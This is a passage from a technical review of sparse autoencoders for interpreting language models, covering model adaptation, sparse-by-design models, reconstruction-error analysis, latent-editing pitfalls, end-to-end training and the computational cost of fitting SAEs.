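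Lai and Heimersheim did not expect joint training to become popular, because it means training a model from scratch with the SAEs attached.

### Holding the SAE fixed and adapting the model

Chen and colleagues freeze a finished SAE and adapt the language model to it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W in place and adds a correction AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. If W is 2,304 by 2,304 and r is 64, W has 5.3 million weights and the correction has about 0.3 million.

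They splice the SAE into the model and train only the corrections, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with the SAE in place and those of the original model. Because the target is the original model's output, training does not reward the corrections for predicting the text better than that model does.

The choice of which layers to correct affects what the SAE describes. With JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues changed only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers would alter the SAE's input and could push more or fewer latents over their thresholds. The SAE therefore receives the same activations as in the original model, and the same latents are active. With TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active latents, they could also correct the earlier layers. Those corrections change the activations the SAE receives, so it no longer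 describes the original model.

On the Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens closed between 30 and 55 percent of the loss gap. The experiments varied the number of active latents, dictionary size, layer, rank r and model size (up to 27 billion weights). The benefit was largest for small dictionaries, few active latents and large models, possibly because the gap was larger to begin with. Correcting only the layer after the SAE achieved 88 percent of the improvement from correcting all the later layers. The loss still got worse on 37 percent of tokens.

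The method was also compared with end-to-end SAEs, whose training loss is computed from the model's output. The table gives the hours of training each approach needed to reach a given next-token loss with the SAE spliced into the model.

| Model | Loss reached | TopK SAE with adapted model | End-to-end SAE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 | 37 | 3.1× |
| | 2.59 | 12 | 79 | 6.5× |
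| | 2.58 | 12 | 148 | 12.2× |
| | 2.57 | 12 | 243 | 20.0× |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 | 96 | 10.4× |
| | 2.72 | 12 | 113 | 9.1× |
| | 2.71 | 19 | 135 | 7.1× |
| | 2.70 | 70 | 156 | 2.2× |

On Gemma, an ordinary TopK SAE without adaptation took 59 hours to reach 2.60 and never reached 2.59. The adapted model eventually reached 2.55, but the end-to-end SAE did not. On Llama, the end-to-end SAE did better, reaching 2.67 while the adapted model stopped at 2.70. The end-to-end SAEs may still have been improving when Chen and colleagues stopped training them after more than a week.

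Most of the saving comes from backpropagating through the language model for fewer tokens. An end-to-end SAE needs this for every training token, 2 billion on Gemma, while the corrections needed it for 15 million. Chen and colleagues also estimate that their method is ten million times faster than joint training. They divide Gemma's 6 trillion pretraining tokens by their 15 million, then divide by the 3 percent of weights they trained. The second division overstates the speedup, since the gradient still has to pass through the large frozen matrices. The token counts alone give a factor of 400,000.

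Adaptation makes the most difference when several SAEs are in place at once, which is necessary for tracing how latents in one layer affect latents in another. With seven SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token loss was 7.83, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78. This raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 0.04 percent to 6 percent. With three SAEs, adaptation reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, lower than with one SAE and no adaptation.

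Adapting the model did not make the latents easier to label. On the TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the automated labelling score was 0.832 before adaptation and 0.830 after. Scores did improve on tests of whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others, in one case from 0.448 to 0.526. Without the SAE in place, the adapted models performed about as well as the originals on general benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 2-billion-weight model's score rose from 49.3 to 50.0 percent and the 9-billion-weight model's fell from 70.0 to 68.8 percent.

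Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability work usually studies a frozen model and that changing it "might not be acceptable" for some applications. They argue that splicing in an SAE already changes the model's behaviour, and that adapting the model brings its behaviour closer to the original. This is a good argument for adapting a model that will run with the SAE in place, but a weaker one when the goal is to explain the original model. The smaller gap shows that retrained layers can work from the SAE's reconstruction, but the original layers were never trained to do so and may still use information that the SAE leaves out.

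A related method changes an existing model without using an SAE during training. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while keeping the next-token loss below a set ceiling. The training program adjusted the sparsity penalty to stay below that ceiling, instead of weighing sparsity against prediction with a fixed β. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-weight model, used 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

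In the sparser models, Draye and colleagues could explain particular behaviours with up to four times fewer attention heads. They take this as a sign that much of a transformer's computation is redundant. The experiment shows that a model can work without most of its attention connections after retraining, but it doesn't show how the original model, which had those connections, arrived at its predictions.

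### What a missing latent means

If an SAE has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) points out that either the SAE failed to find the feature or the model never represented the bridge as a distinct pattern. Freezing the model does not help to tell these apart, because an SAE can miss a feature that is present in the model's genuine activations.

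They make a separate SAE unnecessary by having their models apply TopK, with k = 64, to each token's hidden vector in every layer except the last two. The vector is then a sparse code, and its units can be labeled directly. They introduce the restriction gradually over the first fifth of training, because models trained better that way.

The units are part of the model, so they also keep their identity across layers and training checkpoints, unlike the latents of separately fitted SAEs. Takahashi and colleagues followed unit 894 of a 24-layer model, which came to respond to the word "work". For roughly the first thousand training steps it responded to the word only in the lower layers, and later it did so in almost all layers. When the researchers raised this unit's activation in layer 22, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine.

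This removes one of the two explanations for a missing latent, since there was no second fitting that could have failed. But the lack of a Golden Gate unit still does not prove that the model has no representation of the bridge. The model has only 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer, far fewer than the tens of thousands of latents in a typical SAE, so it could represent the bridge through a combination of units that each respond to other things as well.

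The restriction also makes the models much worse. Takahashi and colleagues trained ordinary and TopK models on the same 20 billion tokens. The results below are for 24-layer models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, so lower is better. The other rows are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary, width 1,024 | TopK, width 1,024 | Ordinary, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 |
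|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 56.27 | 30.51 | 64.06 | 32.62 |
| HellaSwag | 32.11 | 25.95 | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.06 | 22.61 | 29.52 | 21.42 |
| OpenBookQA | 21.80 | 23.60 | 25.40 | 27.80 |
| WinoGrande | 48.93 | 49.57 | 53.20 | 52.33 |
| LAMBADA | 31.61 | 33.32 | 38.81 | 35.11 |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the accuracies as "largely on par with the baseline", but this is inconsistent with their own figures. The ARC-Easy test has school science questions, nearly all with four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. At width 1,024, the TopK model's margin over guessing was less than a fifth of the ordinary model's. On HellaSwag, which also has four options, the TopK model was barely above chance. On most of the tests where the two models scored about the same, such as WinoGrande, which has two options,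 the ordinary model was itself close to chance. The exception is LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. An ordinary model with eight layers had slightly better perplexity than the 24-layer TopK model (14.67 against 14.96) and scored 50 percent on ARC-Easy.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found a way to test the SAE's contribution to the ambiguity. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and applied the TopK restriction only inside the MLP layers. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active on any token, so the layer's output is a sum of at most 8 vectors, one per active neuron. Researchers can read all 8,192 vectors directly from the weights. The neurons were also fairly easy to label, with an automated score of 0.866 compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse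 model needed MLP layers eight times as wide to match that loss.

Korznikov and colleagues then fitted a TopK SAE to the outputs of one of these layers, with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. These conditions are nearly ideal for an SAE, because the outputs really are sparse sums and its dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are true vectors. Its normalised squared error was only 0.038. For each true vector, they then found the latent with the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average cosine was 0.465, which corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average roughly 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true vectors, but it recovered most of them poorly.

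When no latent matches a neuron in this model, the error comes from the SAE, because the neuron exists and the model uses it. The result held for other values of k and for two other kinds of SAE, where the average stayed between 0.365 and 0.469. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, although reconstructing rare ones does little to reduce an SAE's loss, and the model is tiny. But if an SAE can reconstruct a layer's outputs this well from mostly wrong directions, low reconstruction error on a large model is poor evidence that the SAE's dictionary is complete or correct.

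### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted a model's weights rather than its activations, which TopK models restrict. A circuit here is the set of parts a model uses for a particular behaviour, together with the connections between them. They were concerned that circuits built post hoc from learned directions "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms".

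The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept across many neurons.

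Gao and colleagues looked for circuits using 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same next-token loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

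Gao and colleagues' best evidence for such an account is a prediction that came true. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. In their account, the model decides by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When they gave the model long nested lists, it started closing them with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

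The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), presents the approach as a complement to studying ordinary networks after training. A year later, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

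Follow-up work has shown that a model built to be readable can still be misread. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on simple stories, although the sparse models had little or no advantage on one of three tasks. Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task, producing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Since training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsense task, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

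Another of Drori's tests used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun refers to the first. The search used only sentences in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many circuits gave it a probability near zero because they relied on the wrong rule. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

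Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted a rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, restoring it everywhere else did not, and both results held on new text. By their strictest standard, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent in a sparse model of Drori's had such a rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short explanation.

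Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" at every layer that translate one model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example.

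This is again post-hoc interpretation because the ordinary model stays fixed, but the tool for interpreting it now includes an entire sparse model. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be regarded as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The ordinary model may therefore represent something even if the sparse model has no unit for it, just as a model may represent something for which an SAE has no latent.

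### Which model a finding is about

Each approach supports claims about a different model.

| Approach | What training changes | What a finding describes directly | What a claim about the original or an ordinary model still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc SAE | The SAE | The model in use | Evidence that the latents match features the model uses |
| Joint training, as by Lai and Heimersheim | The SAE and the whole model | A new model | Evidence that ordinary models have the same features |
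| Adapting a model to its SAE, as by Chen and colleagues | Corrections to the model | The adapted model; also the original's activations if only later layers change | Evidence that the original's later layers use the same information |
| Sparse activations or weights from the start | A new model | That new model | Evidence that ordinary models work the same way |
| Bridges to an ordinary model | The sparse model and the bridges | The sparse model | Evidence that the bridges link matching mechanisms |

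Changing the model can make it simpler to describe, and when the units are built in, researchers can check an interpretation method against them. But to draw conclusions about a model already in use, researchers must then show both that the description fits the altered model and that the altered model works like the one in use. Freezing the model makes the second step unnecessary. They must still show that the description fits the frozen model, with whatever structure ordinary training produced.

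## Whether the reconstruction stands for what the model computes

Because a frozen model doesn't change, researchers can rerun it at any time to check the SAE against it. They can replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, study what the reconstruction leaves out, or edit a single latent and see how the output changes.

### What splicing measures, and what it misses

Even a small loss gap (the rise in next-token loss after splicing in the reconstruction) can mean a large drop in ability, because the last small improvements in a model's loss take most of its training compute. When Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 in 2024, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

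In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures for Pythia-1.4B, whose unmodified loss is 2.260. They chose four layers and fitted a linear map from each to the next. Each later SAE learned only the part of the activation that the map did not predict. When every SAE received activations from an unmodified run, the best loss was 2.398, with 320 active latents per SAE. The geometric mean probability of the correct token was therefore about 13 percent lower than in the unmodified model.

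Ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance than the new method (0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.78 to 0.86) but gave a higher loss at every sparsity. The comparison isn't quite even, because at the fourth layer the new method's reconstruction combines the codes of all four SAEs, up to 1,280 latents, while an ordinary SAE uses 320.

The loss gap depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first token is correct, and splicing changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss gap is zero, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0.42. Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel out across passages. If splicing raises the loss by 0.5 on one passage and lowers it by 0.4 on another, the gap is 0.05, although the average size of the change is 0.45.

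The KL divergence avoids both problems, but an average over ordinary text can still miss damage to a particular ability. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve what simple readouts can decode from an activation. In all three pairs tested, splicing the new SAE into GPT-2 gave a KL divergence 1 to 3 percent lower than splicing in the ordinary one, measured on 2,048 passages of web text. But in all three pairs, the new SAE also distorted the model's preference between a correct and an incorrect name more than the ordinary one did.

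Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use splicing to put an upper limit on the original model's expected loss. They collect the latents that are active on a sample of text, and then let the SAE use only those. The limit has three terms:

original loss ≤ loss with the restricted SAE + ε + Δη

Here ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE spliced in, so increases and decreases can't cancel. Restricting the SAE to the collection changes the loss only on inputs that need a latent outside it. If these are a fraction η of inputs, and the loss can vary by at most Δ, the restriction changes the average loss by at most Δη. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate all three terms on new text and add a margin for sampling error.

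Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a limit as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, and obtained informative limits for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This standard is easy to meet, since guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Later layers of Llama-3-8B gave tighter limits because their reconstructions were better and the rest of the network amplified the errors less. This pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. The limits apply to the reconstruction as a whole, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about individual latents.

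Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simple case where every activation is a multiple of one direction. Take the direction (1, 0, 0) and the activation (2, 0, 0), and consider two TopK SAEs with k = 2:

- the first has latents with directions (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0);
- the second has latents with directions (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995).

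With both latents at strength 10, each SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, so the loss gap is zero. Yet all four directions are almost at right angles to the true one, and each SAE's directions are almost at right angles to the other SAE's. There are infinitely many such SAEs. An L1 penalty would favour a latent along the true direction, which needs a total strength of 2 instead of 20, but TopK training with k = 2 would not.

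### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ would matter less if it were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it could be predicted from the activation x in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations for each. A linear regression on x predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map from x predicted 15 to 72 percent of the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. Noise unrelated to the activation would have given values near zero.

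A missing latent can cause such an error. If an SAE for two-dimensional activations has a latent for the second component but none for the first, its error is always (x₁, 0), a linear function of x. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, and Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the originals. But shrinkage alone would make the error point along x, and the cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

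Engels and colleagues call the part that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error, which suggests that the linear error includes features the smaller SAEs had not learned. The nonlinear error stayed about the same. A slower search for the best code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A wider dictionary or a better encoder may therefore not be enough to remove the nonlinear error.

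To see whether the two parts of the error differ in kind, the researchers trained a new SAE on each. The differences were modest. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated labelling. When they added either part back to the reconstruction, the next-token loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model uses information in both.

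Some of the linear error comes from the choice of training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) fitted SAEs to Gemma-2-9B using only clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear.

The error also seemed to harm the model's predictions more than its size would suggest. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the predictions much more than the random points did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reproduced the effect in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and traced much of it to how the random points were chosen.

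Those points were spread equally in all directions, but a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. As a simplified example, suppose later layers respond to only 100 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. On average, 13 percent of a random error's squared length is in those dimensions. An error made up of missing features has all of its squared length there, so it does as much harm as a random error 2.8 times as long.

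An earlier comparison moved from the original activation towards a random one, but this partly subtracts the original, which has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the random error. With this baseline, random errors changed the model's predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and this variation remains unexplained.

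SAEs may also miss how latents combine. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), researchers built artificial activations by adding latents together. GPT-2's output hardly changes when a real activation moves a short distance, but the artificial activations had no such plateau, even when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents.

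### Editing a latent while keeping the error

To test what a latent does, researchers change its strength and observe the model's output. If they change the code from z to z′ and pass on the decoded result, b_dec + W_dec z′, they also remove the error e. They then can't tell which change affected the output. Since x = b_dec + W_dec z + e, they can add the error back:

x′ = b_dec + W_dec z′ + e = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

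Lamsiyah and colleagues write the same edit as h′ = h + D(z′ − z). If only latent i changes, the edit just adds (z′_i − z_i)d_i to the original activation.

The TopK SAE from earlier, with k = 1, reconstructs the activation (2, 3) as (0, 3), using the latent with direction (0, 1) at strength 3. The error is (2, 0). If the later layers add the activation's two components, the original output is 5.

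| Strength of the latent | Activation, error dropped | Output | Activation, error kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no edit) | (0, 3) | 3 | (2, 3) | 5 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |

Lowering the latent's strength from 3 to 1 reduces the output by 2 when the error stays in place. Without the error, the output falls from 5 to 1, but removing the error alone causes half of that fall.

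If the error contains part of the feature being turned off, keeping the error preserves that part. In the earlier ReLU example, shrinkage gave this latent a strength of 2.8 instead of 3, so turning it off changes (2, 3) to (2, 0.2) and leaves a little of the second component. The edited activation may also be one that the model would never produce, in which case the model's response to it reveals little about normal operation. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls such as random edits of the same size and replacement strengths that occur naturally.

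The dictionary's geometry can also exaggerate the effect of removing a latent. In the example with an activation of (2, 0, 0) and two latents at strength 10, removing both latents moves the activation by a distance of 2, but removing only one moves it by 10, to (1, −9.95, 0). Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't correct this, because the error is zero. A researcher could easily take the large effect as evidence that the latent is important to the model, when it comes from the SAE's choice of directions.

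### When a successful edit gives the wrong explanation

An edit can produce exactly the expected output by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2024, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with three-component activations. The later layers add the second and third components and do not use the first. The first component differs between inputs A and B but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so only the third accounts for the difference in output.

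| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, edited along (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, with only A's third component | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the difference, and copies A's value along that direction into B. The difference between the activations is (2, 0, 1), and its projection onto the direction is (1, 1, 0). The edited B gives the same output as A because the edit took a signal from the component that later layers ignore and wrote it into the one that is normally inactive, so the matching output does not confirm the suspicion.

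An SAE latent with this direction would be active on A and inactive on B, and adding it to B would change the output as expected. The researcher can see the mistake by copying A's components into B one at a time. Neither the first nor the second changes B's output, but the third changes it from 0 to 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues give this as an example of what can go wrong, and don't suggest that all SAEs have the problem.

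If removing a single latent doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the corresponding feature, because it may compute the same thing in two ways. For example, if the output is the larger of two components and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Tested one at a time, neither component would seem to matter, although the model uses both.

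### Training the SAE on the model's output

The usual squared error counts every part of an activation equally, whether or not later layers use it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced end-to-end SAEs, which train on the spliced model's output instead:

L = KL divergence from the original output + λ × L1 penalty

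This end-to-end loss doesn't require x̂ to resemble x. In the three-component example above, input A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1. If an SAE returned (0, 1, 0), the model would still output 1 with its original weights, but it would compute that output by a route it doesn't normally use for A.

Braun and colleagues saw this risk and tested a second version, which also penalises the squared difference between the original and spliced activations at each later layer. This version has no such term at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE isn't directly penalised there for leaving out information that doesn't matter later. But the residual stream carries the activation forward, so anything left out is also missing from later layers' activations, where the added term penalises it. They acknowledge that the term may encourage the SAE to learn less important features.

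The SAEs had 46,080 latents and were fitted to the middle of GPT-2 Small using about 400 million tokens. The table compares three of them that have similar loss gaps.

| Training loss | L0 | Latents alive | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at the SAE's own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

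At the same L0, both end-to-end versions had less than 45 percent of the ordinary SAE's loss gap. Longer training and a larger dictionary did not noticeably help the ordinary SAE. The version with later-layer terms scored at least as well as the ordinary SAE on automated labelling.

The SAE trained only on the output did reach it through different computations in the later layers, where its errors were much larger than the ordinary SAE's. Two runs with different random seeds also learned quite different directions. Many dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same output, so matching the output does not identify the features that the model uses. With the added term, errors at later layers were close to the ordinary SAE's, and different seeds gave similar directions.

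Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure loses its value once it becomes a training target. They replied that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for this directly. That justifies the training method, but training for performance makes the loss gap weaker evidence that the latents are right. Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents by adding inactive ones to GPT-2's activations. End-to-end latents did not affect the output more than ordinary ones, and latents trained only on the output had the least effect.

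Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and then fine-tuned them on 25 million tokens with

L = ½ (squared error + α × KL divergence)

For each batch, α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence. If these are 0.2 and 0.001, α is 200 and the loss is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The loss therefore stays on the scale of the original squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first stage keeps its relative weight.

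Fine-tuning reduced the loss gap by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, in about half the time, but did worse with 20. Adapting the language model to the SAE gave similar improvements, and combining methods added little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error. If so, part of a typical loss gap is weak evidence of whether the dictionary has the right features.

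Other tests gave mixed results. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved scores for detecting known concepts from a few latents and for changing one attribute of an entity without affecting its other attributes, but it lowered scores for removing an unwanted association from a classifier. A smaller loss gap does not reliably make an SAE better for such tasks.

### Four claims about an SAE

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that are easy to confuse: that an SAE has recovered the true directions, that a latent has a certain meaning, that the model uses it in a certain way, and that it is useful for some task. None implies the others, so each needs its own evidence.

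| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Low reconstruction error | A match with known true directions |
| Meaning | A label based on selected examples | Correct predictions on new text, including similar cases where the latent should be inactive |
| Mechanism | A change in behaviour without proper controls | Edits that control for reconstruction error, together with tests of other routes |
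| Usefulness | A few selected successes | Gains over comparable methods, with checks for side effects and robustness |

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the true features of artificial data. A BatchTopK SAE reconstructed the data well but matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features in the same setting.

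An SAE's usefulness can depend on details outside the SAE, such as the prompt template. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which editing sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B improved a classification score by 37 points with one template and by 3 points with another.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested prediction and mechanism separately. Across eight datasets, they looked for latents that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly. They varied the prompt format and the order of the answers, and filtered out latents that mainly tracked the format, the answer letter or the topic. They then edited the remaining candidates one at a time by turning the latent off, setting it to its average strength or raising it, while keeping the reconstruction error.

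The latents predicted wrong answers. Editing them within the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between answers more than editing randomly chosen active latents did, and it corrected more wrong answers. But the edits rarely changed the model's answer, and the same edit could push the model towards the right answer with one prompt format and away from it with another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that these latents reflect competition between possible answers in a particular context, not the mechanism that causes the errors.

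## What the fitting costs, and what happens when the model is trained again

Fitting one SAE takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model it describes. Fitting SAEs for every layer takes considerable computation, and researchers may have to repeat some of it each time a developer trains the model further.

### Where the saving comes from

Korznikov and colleagues, for example, fitted SAEs with 73,728 latents to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million training tokens. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training it takes about six, because the program also has to carry the gradient back through the network and calculate the change to each weight.

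The SAE's two matrices have about 340 million weights, so training takes about 2 billion operations per token. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion weights: 2 billion in its 26 blocks and 0.6 billion in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Computing an activation at layer 12 requires only the first 13 blocks, since the numbering starts at 0. Those blocks have 1 billion weights and take another 2 billion operations per token. Training an end-to-end SAE also requires running the rest of the model.

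| Billions of operations per token | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 blocks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rest of the model, original activation | – | 3.2 |
| Rest of the model, reconstruction spliced in | – | 3.2 |
| Gradient back through the rest of the model | – | 3.2 |
| Training the SAE | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 13.6 |

Training the ordinary SAE on 500 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Google pretrained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.1 × 10²² operations, or 15,000 times as many. (Chen and colleagues assumed 6 trillion tokens in their comparison with joint training, which would triple the ratio.) The SAE takes about a quarter as much computation per token, but most of the difference comes from training it on 4,000 times fewer tokens. It needs fewer because it only has to describe a model that has already learned from its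 2 trillion. Joint training loses this larger reduction because the model needs its whole pretraining run anyway.

An Nvidia A100 running at its maximum speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second would finish the fitting in under two hours, but Korznikov and colleagues report about 12. Programs rarely come close to the maximum speed because moving data and updating weights also take time. The 12-hour figure is also rough, since they report the same time for their SAEs on Llama-3-8B, which need more than three times as many operations.

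Researchers can save more computation by recording the activations once and using them for several SAEs. Fitting the 15 fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues fitted at layer 12 would take 60 billion operations per token if the model ran separately for each SAE, and 32 billion if it ran once for all of them. End-to-end SAEs allow much less reuse because every reconstruction has to pass through the model's later layers.

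Each stored activation in the example has 2,304 numbers, or 4,608 bytes at 16 bits per number, so 500 million of them fill about 2.3 terabytes. Storage grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the width of the activation and the bytes per number. For each place in Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues stored 8 billion activations at 32 bits per number, which took about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

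Reading the data fast enough is a separate problem, because an SAE is so shallow that each training step is short. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than a gibibyte of activations per second. Lieberum and colleagues set up servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to several training runs, such as those for SAEs with different sparsity penalties.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) regenerated activations instead of storing them, since an activation in Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8,000 bytes and a token only 2. Their program fills a buffer with activations, trains the SAE on half of them in random order, and then runs the model to refill the buffer. This works on a single A100, whereas they estimate that storing the activations would need about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that they had to generate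 the same activations again for each size of SAE. Regeneration therefore suits a team with little hardware and only a few SAEs to train, but storage is better for training many SAEs at the same place in the model.

### From one SAE to a public suite

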